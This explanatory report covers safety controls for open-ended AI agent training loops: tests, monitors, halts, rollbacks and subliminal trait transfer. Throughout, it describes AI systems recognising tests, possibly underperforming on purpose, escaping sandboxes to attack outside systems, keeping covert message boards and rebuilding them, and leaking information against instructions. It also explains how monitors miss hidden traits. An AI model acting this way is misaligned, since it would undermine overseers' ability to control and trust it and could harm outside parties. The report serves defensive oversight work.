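Two tests of Astra show how much the choice of test can matter. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible hacking tasks and checked whether they went beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%. But in a different simulation, built by the UK AI Security Institute and described in OpenAI's system card, Astra took malicious actions outside the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs. This fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions clearly ruled out internet access. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its behaviour.

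Supervisors can partly correct for agents recognising tests by separately analysing the runs where an agent shows no sign of doing so. When OpenAI did this with its replayed coding tasks, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor. That is decent evidence of a real improvement, though the models may have recognised some tests without showing it.

Capability tests should normally be less affected, because an agent that recognises one usually has no reason to do worse. A tripwire that deletes agents for scoring above the trigger changes this. In one of the scenarios that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, awareness of the test increased during training when the model learned that a high score would block its deployment, but not when it learned that a low score would. Deletion similarly penalises high scores, so it favours agents that lack the dangerous skill, but also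 agents that have it and for some reason don't show it in the test.

Deliberate underperformance may be very hard to detect. Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that if Astra tried it covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". The concern comes largely from experiments in which testers told the model to underperform, which are evidence that it can do so but not that it tends to do so unprompted.

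If a lineage's score on the cyber exercises falls during a loop while its ordinary coding score keeps rising, that would justify a deep test of a few agents from that lineage, because the two skills overlap a lot.

### Remedies and their costs

Held-back tests are the most direct remedy. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues used the test tasks only for final evaluation. They point out that this prevents leaks but doesn't stop agents from gaming the score used in training.

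A test used to delete agents can't be a held-back test, because it influences which agents the loop keeps. Supervisors who want to delete agents therefore need a second test that never leads to deletion, mainly to measure how well the routine test works. Suppose that early in the run the routine test flags 17 of 20 hazardous agents that the held-back test finds, and a month later it flags only 6 of 20. The routine test has become much weaker, so few alarms from it would not mean that few agents are hazardous.

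Held-back tests would cost $2,000 a day if they made up 10 of the 50 daily full tests in the example run, and finding 20 hazardous agents could take a long time if they are rare. The held-back test also becomes less reliable if developers keep adjusting the loop until the test gives good results, because the developers are then selecting for good results on that test themselves.

Independent monitors make it harder for one blind spot to protect an agent. If three monitors each catch 20% of the hard-to-detect agents, and their errors are independent, together they catch

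$$1-0.8^3\approx49\%.$$

However, deleting every agent that any of the three monitors flags has the same effect as three rounds of deletion at once, so 98% of the remaining hazardous agents would be hard to detect. Using three monitors also produces more false alarms. If each one wrongly flags 5% of harmless agents, together they flag about 71 of the 500 daily newcomers, compared with 25 for a single monitor.

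Monitors that examine different evidence are more likely to make different errors. OpenAI compares monitors that see only a model's reasoning, only its actions, or both. A monitor that sees only actions can catch many highly destructive ones but has trouble telling deliberate underperformance from inability. It makes sense to let at least one monitor record its findings without ever deleting an agent.

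Rotating the tests works when an agent is hard to detect with one particular test but not with others. If supervisors switch to a new test in the second round, and it catches 90% of both groups, 17 of the 1,000 hazardous agents remain instead of 73. But somebody has to keep writing new tests, and scores from different versions aren't comparable unless the versions are run side by side for a while. Rotation also does little against agents that recognise tests in general.

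The last remedy is to stop the loop and change its conditions. Suppose there are ten hard-to-detect hazardous agents, each with a 20% chance of being caught. The chance that at least one of them sets off an alarm is

$$1-0.8^{10}\approx89\%.$$

Deletion would remove two of the ten on average and leave eight to breed, whereas stopping the run halts all ten. Developers can then look for what produced the flagged agent, such as a task that rewards the behaviour or a loophole in the scoring, and fix it before restarting from an earlier state. Barring the flagged agent from having offspring while the loop continues would have the same problem as deletion, because the loop would still breed from the agents that the test missed.

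A three-day stop would mean 1,500 fewer new agents in the example run, so the developers should confirm the alarm before stopping. Stopping also doesn't completely remove the selection pressure, because developers who try different conditions until the alarm stops going off are also selecting for agents that don't trigger it. However, they make perhaps ten such choices in a run instead of thousands.

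### When deletion is still worth doing

In the first example, deletion removes 927 of the 1,000 hazardous agents in two rounds, and it would be unreasonable to keep them all just to preserve the test's accuracy. Even the hard-to-detect agents become rarer relative to the safe ones, because the test still catches a fifth of them each round. Selection on a check can also produce real improvements, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent with 1.67 points. Sakana AI says that many of the loop's other solutions also addressed the problem.

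But that last advantage disappears if the hazardous trait helps an agent reproduce. Suppose the trait gives agents $r$ times as many offspring as others and the test catches a share $d$ of them. While the trait is rare, it spreads if

$$r(1-d)>1.$$

The trait would need to give agents more than ten times as many offspring to spread despite a test that catches 90% of cases, but only more than 1.25 times as many if the test catches 20%. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule for choosing parents gives an agent that solves 60% of its tasks 1.46 times the weight of one that solves 50% and has the same number of children. Cheating that raised an agent's score from 50% to 60% would therefore spread despite the weaker test, but not despite the stronger one.

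Deleting agents that fail the test is reasonable when the test catches nearly every kind of hazardous agent and a held-back test confirms that it still does. Deletion is also safer after the run has ended, when developers are choosing which agents to release and the survivors will have no descendants. If the test is weak and the hazardous trait raises an agent's score, developers should stop the loop instead, especially if they have no second test to detect what the first one misses.

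## Stopping the loop when a threshold is crossed

A decision to stop a loop can be hard to carry out. The alarm may be false, the person on duty may not know whether they have the authority to halt an expensive run, and dozens of agents will be in the middle of a task when the order comes. Developers should decide how to handle these problems before the first alarm, because every hour of delay uses up some of the safety margin built into the trigger level for response time.

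### From alarm to halt

In a run like the example, a halt could go as follows:

1. The alarm automatically bars the flagged agent and its lineage from becoming parents.
2. Within a fixed time, someone repeats the test on a fresh copy of the agent and checks that the sandbox and the scoring worked properly.
3. The person on duty picks a response from a list that the developers wrote in advance.
4. If the response is a full stop, the loop draws no more parents and cancels the jobs waiting in its queue.
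5. Supervisors cut the running agents off from the network and the archive, then freeze them.
6. Before anyone repairs or deletes anything, supervisors copy the agents' memories, files and logs.

A brief hold is cheap enough to start before anyone confirms the alarm. The example run would spend about $137,500 a day on making agents at the Darwin Gödel Machine's cost of about $275 each, so even stopping the whole loop for half an hour would waste at most $2,900. If one alarm in 20 is real, that stop is worthwhile as long as it prevents more than about $57,000 of damage per real alarm. A three-day stop would have to prevent more than $8.25 million, so it needs better evidence that the alarm is real.

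A repeated test provides some of that evidence. Suppose that 1% of tested agents are hazardous, and that the test flags 90% of those and 2% of the harmless ones. A flagged agent then has a 31% chance of being hazardous. If a second, independent test also flags it, the chance rises to 95%. If the second test is clean, the chance falls to 4.4%, which is still more than four times the original 1%. After one clean repeat, supervisors could let the rest of the loop continue, but they should test that agent more deeply before it has any offspring.

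*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that both technical staff and leaders should be able to start an emergency pause. The proposal is for a government project to build AI that matches or exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks, but it also suits a training loop. The people who see an alarm first are rarely the people in charge, so anyone on duty should be able to stop the loop without asking. A mistaken stop wastes only some computing time. Restarting should require approval from more people, because a mistaken restart can do much more damage.

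Warnings also have to reach those people. Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, a US government system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, it cut the time such reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of isolated environments during cybersecurity evaluations and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had noticed agents getting forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't understand how significant this was.

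The same case is a good argument for the sixth step. Agents that were supposed to work separately had been leaving each other messages in a shared internal service. The security team rebuilt the service in early July, which erased the messages before the leaders in charge knew the message board existed. The evaluations resumed, and by July 8 the agents had set up another message board. Freezing agents instead of shutting them down also preserves the contents of their working memory, but cutting their network access has to come first if they are attacking something outside.

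### Why a loop on many machines is hard to stop

Suppose the example run is spread over 200 machines and scoring one agent takes four hours. The loop makes about 21 agents an hour, so about 83 are in progress at any moment. If the halt only stops the loop from drawing new parents, those 83 will still finish and enter the archive over the next four hours, and some may descend from the flagged agent.

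The order to stop may also fail to reach every machine. If each of the 200 machines has a 99% chance of receiving it, the chance that all of them do is only

$$0.99^{200}\approx13\%,$$

and on average two machines keep running. A machine that can choose parents from its own copy of the archive could then continue the loop by itself.

Developers can limit this by giving each machine permission to work for only five minutes at a time. A machine that can't renew its permission stops on its own, so a lost message delays the halt by five minutes at most. They can also label every job with a number that goes up by one at each halt, and set the archive to reject results with an old number. Late results go into separate storage, where investigators can still read them. But with expiring permissions, a fault in the central controller stops the whole run even when no agent has done anything wrong.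 After this has happened a few times, developers may be tempted to extend the five-minute limit.

Neither method stops a process that an agent has started elsewhere. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) relays a similar concern about large deployed models, which run in data centres around the world. Engineers designed these data centres to have no single point of failure, and the developer may not control all of them.

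Stopping the loop can't recall information that has already left it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that found a faster way to train a small language model and posted it on a public website, despite instructions to share it only internally. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own record attempts.

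### Responses short of a full stop

Not every crossed threshold justifies stopping everything. Supervisors can choose from at least four responses:

| Response | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the loop | A skill is growing faster than expected but is still below the trigger | Every agent keeps running |
| Close one region of tasks | The behaviour appears mainly on one kind of task | The loop may invent similar tasks elsewhere |
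| Isolate a lineage | Tests find an inherited skill in one branch and not in others | Undetected agents keep breeding |
| Pause everything | The cause is unknown, unrelated lineages have the skill, or an agent has got out | All useful work stops |

Slowing the loop mainly gives the testers time to catch up. If it produces 250 new agents a day instead of 500, the same testing budget covers a fifth of them instead of a tenth. Slowing the loop needs its own warning level below the trigger. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly recommends a significant buffer between the capabilities that staff must report and those that lead to a pause.

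Closing a region of tasks can be effective if supervisors know which region to close. In the July evaluation, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the Hugging Face incident, 93% came from those 198. Removing about a fifth of the tasks might therefore have prevented much of the trouble, although this is far easier to see in hindsight. It would also be a loss in an open-ended loop, where unsolved tasks are often the ones worth learning from.

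Isolating a lineage means preventing it from reproducing and cutting it off from shared tools, skill libraries and services. Otherwise, unrelated agents can pick up the dangerous skill. Like deletion, isolation selects for whatever the test missed, so it is a poor choice when the test is weak.

When supervisors don't know how far a problem has spread, it seems better to halt the loop broadly and then resume parts of it, because agents outside a narrow restriction can keep spreading the skill during the investigation. After the July incident, OpenAI paused all frontier-model work in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. For minor alarms, a narrow response is enough. OpenAI's monitor for long-running models can pause a single session, and the user can resume it if the alarm was false.

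### OpenAI's measures of August 2026

OpenAI used several of these responses that summer. On August 7, it concluded that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. It paused only the internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

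OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes broader measures. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while staff strengthened the research environments and attacked them to look for weaknesses. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold so that smaller runs could first provide evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards.

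OpenAI's new monitoring system uses simple detectors to examine a model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something worrying. If a critical security boundary has probably failed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

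The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. Inference means running the model, as opposed to updating its weights. If monitored inference made up half of a run's computing, the monitoring would add about 10% to the total.

The 30-minute rule is attractive because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. A loop's supervisors could adopt it directly if serious alerts are rare. If they applied it to each of the 26 daily reports in the earlier example of a judge model, they could spend up to 13 hours a day investigating.

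OpenAI estimates that its new monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. On August 26, it also promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, and said it eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

### The run that continued after the alert

On September 20, an OpenAI research model in a restricted training environment got an answer from a chatbot on the public internet. According to Stan, an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically, but it kept going. Zinner (2026), in *What Would It Take to Restart?*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff stopped the run by hand about two and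 a half hours after the alert, five times the 30 minutes the August rule allows for severe alerts.

The model seems to have gained little from its access. OpenAI nevertheless stopped all inference with its most capable models. This was the second pause in less than three months (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*).

The September case was a training run for a single model, and the August measures covered training and testing of single models, not open-ended loops. In a loop, the same delay could have effects that continue after the run's outside activity ends. The example run would make another 52 agents in two and a half hours, and any of them could inherit the behaviour that set off the alarm.

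In this case, the detector worked and the halt did not. They are separate mechanisms, and a tripwire needs both. If detection works 95% of the time and halting works 80% of the time, and the failures are independent, the tripwire works in

$$0.95\times0.80=76\%$$

of cases. Improving detection to 99% raises this only to 79%, while improving halting to 95% raises it to 90%. Zinner notes that OpenAI's public summary of its safety case, the argument for why the run could proceed safely, covered keeping the model off the internet and detecting a breach. It didn't say what should happen after detection, although the full internal document may have.

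A drill can find such a fault before a real emergency. Supervisors could deliberately set off the cyber alarm by putting a harmless agent into the loop, then record when the alert arrived, when someone acknowledged it, when the last new agent started and when the archive accepted its last result. They should sometimes do this without warning the people on duty, and use the measured response time when they set the trigger.

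A few successful drills are weak evidence that a halt works reliably. Ten successes in a row are still compatible with a halt that fails up to 26% of the time, and lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60. Developers can test the automatic parts that often, for instance by running drills on a small copy of the loop every night. The human decisions will have to rely on fewer drills and clearer instructions.

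Few developers publicly commit to regular drills. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* singles out Nvidia for promising them. Five of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on their procedures for raising and handling an emergency. Stan reports that California's governor signed an executive order in September 2026 directing state officials to promote a regularly tested kill switch for the most advanced models.

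### Commitments to pause

The same 2025 assessment compared what the companies had promised to do if their safeguards proved inadequate. Four scored 50% for their commitment to pause, and the other eight scored 25% or less:

| Developer | Commitment in the assessed framework | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Halt further development at critical capability levels | No mention of withdrawing released models |
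| Anthropic | Pause training of more capable models | Weaker wording for models in use |
| Meta | Stop development if safeguards fail | Applies only if the model "uniquely" enables the threat |
| xAI | "May" temporarily shut down the system | Leaves the decision open |

These scores measure how clear the documents are and may not reflect what a company would do. Anthropic later removed its commitment to pause unilaterally in version 3 of its policy and published a long explanation. Yet it has since paused some training after Claude took unauthorized actions, and it also delayed pretraining in November. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, report that the company had earlier said a pause wouldn't be necessary if people followed its safety rules.

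OpenAI's August decision illustrates the opposite problem. Its framework promised a halt at critical capability levels, but when the company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached one, it continued some work with the model under stricter controls. That may be reasonable if the halt is meant to last only until the safeguards are good enough, but outsiders still can't predict from the written promise how much work will stop. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* later confirmed that the model had reached the critical level and reported that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release.

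Written promises can change quickly too. Anthropic lists three new versions of its policy between late April and early July 2026. It publishes a marked-up comparison with each, so readers can at least see when a commitment has weakened. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is also preparing policy proposals on the speed of AI research.

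American lawmakers disagree about who should have the power to stop an AI system. Stan describes two bills, one that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system and another that would leave shutdown control with the companies. A senator blocked the second bill in September. Either bill could help with a developer that refuses to stop, but the September run continued at a company that wanted to stop it and had trouble doing so.

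### The commercial case against pausing

A pause leaves expensive machines idle and delays products. OpenAI says its new security requirements brought great cost and delays to its research. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* adds that a 20% increase in computing during development would reduce profit margins and make it harder for new companies to enter the field. That somewhat overstates the burden, since OpenAI's 20% figure applies only to the inference it monitors.

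Competition makes a unilateral pause harder to justify. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* cites an argument from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals proceed with weaker safeguards. Several frameworks accordingly measure risk relative to competitors. But if each company can relax its standards whenever another does, they may all end up with standards that none of them would have chosen. The assessment suggests that companies may need to coordinate to prevent this. Until they do, competition gives a company some reason to avoid long pauses of its main models, but much less reason to avoid holding one lineage for half an hour.

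Stopping too briefly also has drawbacks. OpenAI paused for two weeks and later paused again for about a month, and Kahn infers that the first round of improvements was insufficient. A longer first pause might have been less disruptive overall, although nobody knows whether two more weeks would have uncovered the remaining weakness.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is more optimistic. In an interview that Zinner discusses, he called containment failures an engineering problem and said that Nvidia devotes about 80% of the company to verification. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if proper testing increased the computing power needed to develop a model tenfold. Nvidia sells that computing power, so Huang has an interest in this solution. But he agreed that companies shouldn't ship products they can't control.

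### What should permit a restart

Closing the known route is not enough to justify restarting, as OpenAI learned when the agents rebuilt their message board within days of the July repair. After the September incident, OpenAI required proof that the weakness was gone and more attempts by testers to break the system before restarting. It also decided to train a new model instead of resuming the one involved. On October 23, the company said it had resumed frontier training after tightening security and barring internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

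According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company had its strongest models attack the new environments. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. These findings are a good sign that the search was serious, but the results of a fresh attack after the repairs are more important evidence. Before that attack, developers could plant ten weaknesses of their own. If the attackers miss most of them, their failure to find other weaknesses is little evidence that the environments are secure.

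Supervisors of a loop also need to know whether the conditions that produced the dangerous agent have changed. Waiting for new agents is slow. If one agent in 500 had the dangerous behaviour before the repair, supervisors would need to see about 1,500 new agents without it to be 95% confident that the rate has fallen, which would cost $300,000 with full tests. Repeating the situation in which the behaviour appeared is much cheaper. If the behaviour used to recur in one replay out of ten, 29 replays without it provide the same confidence, though only about that situation.

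OpenAI did something similar before it restored limited access to its long-running model earlier in 2026. Staff turned the observed failures into new tests and replayed a small set of past incidents with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be minor. Because of chance and imperfect reconstruction, the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, so a replay with no unwanted actions was weaker evidence for the safeguards than it might seem.

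A reasonable standard for restarting a loop would therefore include an explanation of the cause, clean replays, a fresh attack on the sandbox and a successful drill of the halt. The loop could then restart at a tenth of its normal speed, or 50 new agents a day, so that the example budget would cover a full test of each agent.

The hardest part may be finding someone suitable to judge the evidence. In the assessed frameworks, a company's executives usually make the final decision, although OpenAI's board can reverse its executives' decisions. Executives have the best access to information, but they also bear the losses from each day of delay. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a written safety case before each new stage, give a technically qualified board binding authority, and separate the team that estimates the risk from the team that manages it.

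Zinner asks whether outsiders should examine the evidence before a developer restarts. Huang welcomes external auditors, but none of the twelve companies in the 2025 assessment had promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Outside review would take time and require access to sensitive systems, so it is impractical for every held lineage, and two people on duty could release those instead. A restart after a full pause should be rare enough to wait for a review by someone who doesn't answer to the run's managers. If the review took a week, the example run would make 3,500 fewer agents, and its developers should accept that loss before they start the loop.

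## How far to roll back

Before restarting a halted loop, developers have to decide which agents to remove from the archive. Any they leave in with the hazardous trait will keep producing descendants, but removing too many agents discards stepping stones that took weeks to find.

### What developers can remove or restore

The costs below assume the example run and about $275 to make each agent, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

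| Unit | Approximate cost | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | $275 | Its relatives, and anything it wrote to shared storage |
| A lineage of 181 agents | $50,000 | Unrelated agents that copied the skill |
| A cell | $275 for its occupant | Agents with the same skill in other cells |
| A generated task | The practice it offered | What agents have already learned from it |
| A shared skill or memory | Repairs to every agent that relies on it | Private copies of it |
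| The archive, as it was ten days ago | $1.4 million | Tasks, shared memories and trained weights from those ten days |
| The model weights | All training since the earlier version | Code, memories and data that the newer model produced |
| The entire run, as it was ten days ago | $1.4 million, plus any training | The conditions that produced the skill, and any effects outside the run |

If developers clear a cell without also blocking it, MAP-Elites will refill it. Removing a task stops further practice but doesn't remove what agents have already learned from it.

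### Tracing the skill

Suppose a flagged agent inherited a hazardous skill from an ancestor with 180 descendants, and 60 unrelated agents copied the same skill from a shared library. Counting the ancestor, 241 agents may carry the skill. Deleting only the flagged agent leaves 240 of them, and deleting the ancestor and all its descendants still leaves 60. Supervisors have to trace the skill itself to find those 60.

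For this they need a record of every agent's parents, the skills and memories it borrowed, the data it trained on and the tasks it attempted. The record should also give the date of each event and the author of every shared item. The search then works like this:

1. Start with the flagged agent and test everything it came from, such as its parent and its borrowed skills.
2. Move to any source that already had the hazardous skill, and repeat until none of the sources had it. This is the first carrier.
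3. From the first carrier, follow the links forward to its children, to agents that borrowed its skills, and to agents that trained on its outputs or tasks.
4. Do the same for everything reached, ignoring links that date from before the carrier had the skill.
5. Bar all of these agents from reproducing, remove the shared items from use, and test each agent before deleting, repairing or releasing it.

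In the example, the backward search leads from the flagged agent to the ancestor that wrote the skill into the library. The forward search then finds the 180 descendants and the 60 borrowers. The 5,000 agents have ten links each, so a computer would have only 50,000 links to follow, which takes very little compute. Full tests of all 241 carriers would cost $48,200, nearly five days of the testing budget. A test written for this one skill, at $2 per agent, would cost $482.

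If descendants always keep a skill once it appears, supervisors can find where it began by testing the middle of the lineage, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. For 40 generations, this takes about six full tests ($1,200) instead of 40 ($8,000). But if a test misses the skill in an agent that has it, the search moves to the wrong half and places the skill's first appearance too late. A rollback to just before that point would keep some agents that have the skill, so it is worth paying to repeat the tests near the supposed starting point that didn't find it.

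The forward search has the opposite problem, because it can reach nearly every agent in the archive. If every carrier passes something on to three new agents per generation, the eighth generation alone could contain $3^8=6{,}561$ agents, more than the archive holds. A link therefore justifies testing an agent but is not enough to justify deleting it.

Even a clean test may not be enough to justify releasing an agent. Chen and colleagues note that a stored item can have no influence for a while, then regain it when an agent retrieves it again. They also note that a recovery has to cover every place where the item could act later, while one working path is enough to prove an attack. They found little evidence on repairing descendants in the papers they surveyed, so it is unclear how well this sort of tracing would work in a real archive.

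Tracing also can't find agents that discovered the skill independently, so supervisors should still run the $2 test on the whole archive.

### What a snapshot has to contain

Saving the agents' code is not enough to restore a loop. Each missing part causes its own problem:

| Part of the loop | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Each agent's code, memory, tools and weights | The restored agent behaves differently from the original |
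| Parent links and numbers of children | The loop draws parents with the wrong odds |
| Tasks, task generator and scoring code | Old and new scores aren't comparable |
| Shared skills and memories | Agents read lessons written after the snapshot |
| Any network that computes descriptors | Agents land in the wrong cells |
| Optimiser state, if the loop trains weights | The first training steps after the restart may be badly sized |
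| Random seeds and unfinished jobs | Investigators can't replay events, and some agents get lost or counted twice |
| Exact versions of the model and software | The same code gives different results |

Developers can easily overlook the number of children each agent has, although the Darwin Gödel Machine uses it to choose parents. Suppose an agent had no children at the time of the snapshot and nine afterwards. If developers restore the archive but keep the newer count, the nine removed children still reduce the agent's weight to a tenth of what it should be.

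Developers should save the random seeds for the investigation but restart with new ones, because in a fully deterministic loop the old seeds would reproduce the same hazardous agent. Most loops built on language models won't repeat exactly, and a loop that uses another company's hosted model may be impossible to restore if the company has withdrawn that version.

Snapshots also have to go back to before the skill emerged. If a skill existed for 30 days before a test detected it, two weeks of daily snapshots will all contain it. Keeping daily snapshots for a month and weekly ones after that would be a sensible compromise. Snapshots take up little storage when all agents share one frozen model. If each of the 5,000 agents had its own 70-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, one full snapshot would take up 700 terabytes. Many developers instead train a small adapter, a set of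 extra weights added to a shared model. With adapters 1% of the model's size, the total falls to about 7 terabytes.

A rollback should not touch the supervisors' logs and test results, since that would erase the evidence of what went wrong. Supervisors should also practise restoring a snapshot in a sandbox and check that a few of the restored agents score roughly as they did before.

### Traits hidden in training data

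Tracing is most likely to fail when agents are trained on another agent's outputs. A loop that trains model weights might collect successful work from many agents and use it to train new ones. The new agents can pick up traits of the agents that produced the work, even if people check the data and find nothing dangerous.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Subliminal Learning*. They told a model that it loved owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, and removed any output that referred to the trait. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the numbers. The copy chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to the summary in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). In another experiment, a broadly misaligned teacher model passed on its misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers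 filtered out those with bad associations.

A simplified version of the mathematical argument in *Subliminal Learning* shows why the content of the data may not matter. Suppose the teacher and the student start from the same weights, and a small change $\Delta_T$ to those weights gives the teacher its trait. The student takes one small training step of size $\eta$ to imitate the teacher's outputs. Its own weights then change by about

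$$\Delta_S=\eta J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T,$$

where $J$ describes how the outputs respond to changes in the weights. The overlap between the two changes is

$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge0,$$

so the student never moves away from the teacher's change and usually moves towards it, whatever the outputs are about. The argument covers only one small step and needs shared starting weights. Agents in a loop often do share them, because they descend from one model.

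Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary language can carry a trait too. Their teacher, GPT-4.1 nano instructed to love a certain animal, paraphrased sentences unrelated to animals. A judge model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a filter removed telltale words. Students trained on the paraphrases preferred dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral teacher did, and eagles 11.1 points more often. The rise was only two or three points for wolves and elephants, and for owls it could have been chance. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points.

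*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) comes closer to what would happen in a loop. A teacher agent with an unsafe bias worked on safe tasks that didn't call for the biased action. The researchers removed records that contained suspicious keywords and trained a student on the rest, and the student still inherited the teacher's preference for the unsafe action. Keyword filters are fairly crude, so some visible trace of the bias may have remained. In two of the settings, the agents chose a plan but didn't carry it out.

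The effect is less dependable than these results may suggest. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied it in models with public weights in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a common type of adapter, and its rank determines how complex a change it can make. In one experiment, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before it was trained on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. After training, the figure was 20.8% with an adapter of rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights. They also found no effect in Llama 3.1.

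The system prompt mattered just as much. After training with a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT, a rank-8 student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under the same prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt and 0.9% under a prompt that called it Qwen. Nief and colleagues conclude that this makes subliminal learning an unstable way to pass on behaviour. It also means that a supervisor's safety test could miss a trait that is strong inside the loop if the test uses a different prompt.

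Their title slightly overstates their evidence, because the most reliable results come from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method is not public. A trait may also change as it passes from teacher to student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's, so a test for the original trait alone may be too narrow.

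None of these experiments involved an open-ended loop, and the route doesn't exist in loops that never train weights. Where the route exists, supervisors should treat training on a carrier's outputs as a link in the trace, even if the data looks harmless. Gisler and colleagues likewise suggest that tracking where data came from and testing the model that produced it may work where inspecting the content fails.

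### When the restored loop finds the skill again

A restored loop that faces the same tasks and rewards may rediscover the skill. The best evidence on how often such outcomes repeat comes from bacteria. In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from one ancestor, and his laboratory has frozen samples every 500 generations. The flasks contain citrate, which this species normally can't eat when oxygen is present. One population evolved the ability to do so after about 31,500 generations.

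The frozen samples work like snapshots. In *Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) used them to restart the successful population from different points in its history. In one experiment, they let 72 restarted populations evolve for up to 3,700 generations. Four again evolved the ability to eat citrate, and all four came from samples taken after generation 30,000. The researchers found no citrate-eaters among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor or 9 trillion cells from the first 15,000 generations. They concluded that some mutation before generation 20,000 had made this ability more likely to evolve later, but had not produced it.

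The most recent clean snapshot is therefore the cheapest one to restore but probably also the one from which the skill is most likely to return. Suppose that one new agent in 20,000 finds the skill when the loop starts from scratch, and one in 2,000 when the archive already contains the right stepping stones. Over ten days, or 5,000 new agents, the chance of rediscovery is

$$1-e^{-5{,}000/20{,}000}\approx22\%\qquad\text{or}\qquad1-e^{-5{,}000/2{,}000}\approx92\%.$$

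Going further back can also erase useful discoveries, which may not come back. Even among the populations restarted from late samples, most didn't evolve the ability again.

How often an outcome repeats also depends on what the environment rewards. In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) grew bacteria under conditions that favoured citrate-eaters much more directly, and the ability appeared in as few as 12 generations. If a loop's scoring directly rewards a hazardous skill, the skill could reappear very quickly, even from an early snapshot.

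Loops built on language models may repeat themselves more than bacteria do, because the same model keeps proposing the changes. When Lu and colleagues ran repeated searches with one model, they found similar tasks, and OpenAI's agents soon replaced their lost message board. Both cases are reasons to expect a dangerous skill to return after a rollback, though neither measures how often that happens.

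Developers therefore have to change something besides the state. If a task rewarded the behaviour, they should remove the task or change its scoring, and if a gap in the sandbox made the skill useful, they should close the gap. They should also test every newcomer for the skill. Checks before admission can't replace this, because the ones Lin and colleagues tried only halved the harmful updates.

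To test whether the changes are enough, developers could restart 20 small copies of the loop with different seeds and make 50 agents in each, for about $275,000. If no copy found the skill, the developers could be 95% confident that the chance of any one copy finding it was below 14%. That is only moderately reassuring, because the real run makes 50 agents every two and a half hours.

### Removing the skill without restoring anything

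Developers who don't want to lose weeks of progress may prefer to repair the agents they have. If the skill is a piece of code, they can delete it and test the result. Simple repairs to an agent's behaviour are less promising, because the ones Shao and colleagues tried undid only part of the damage.

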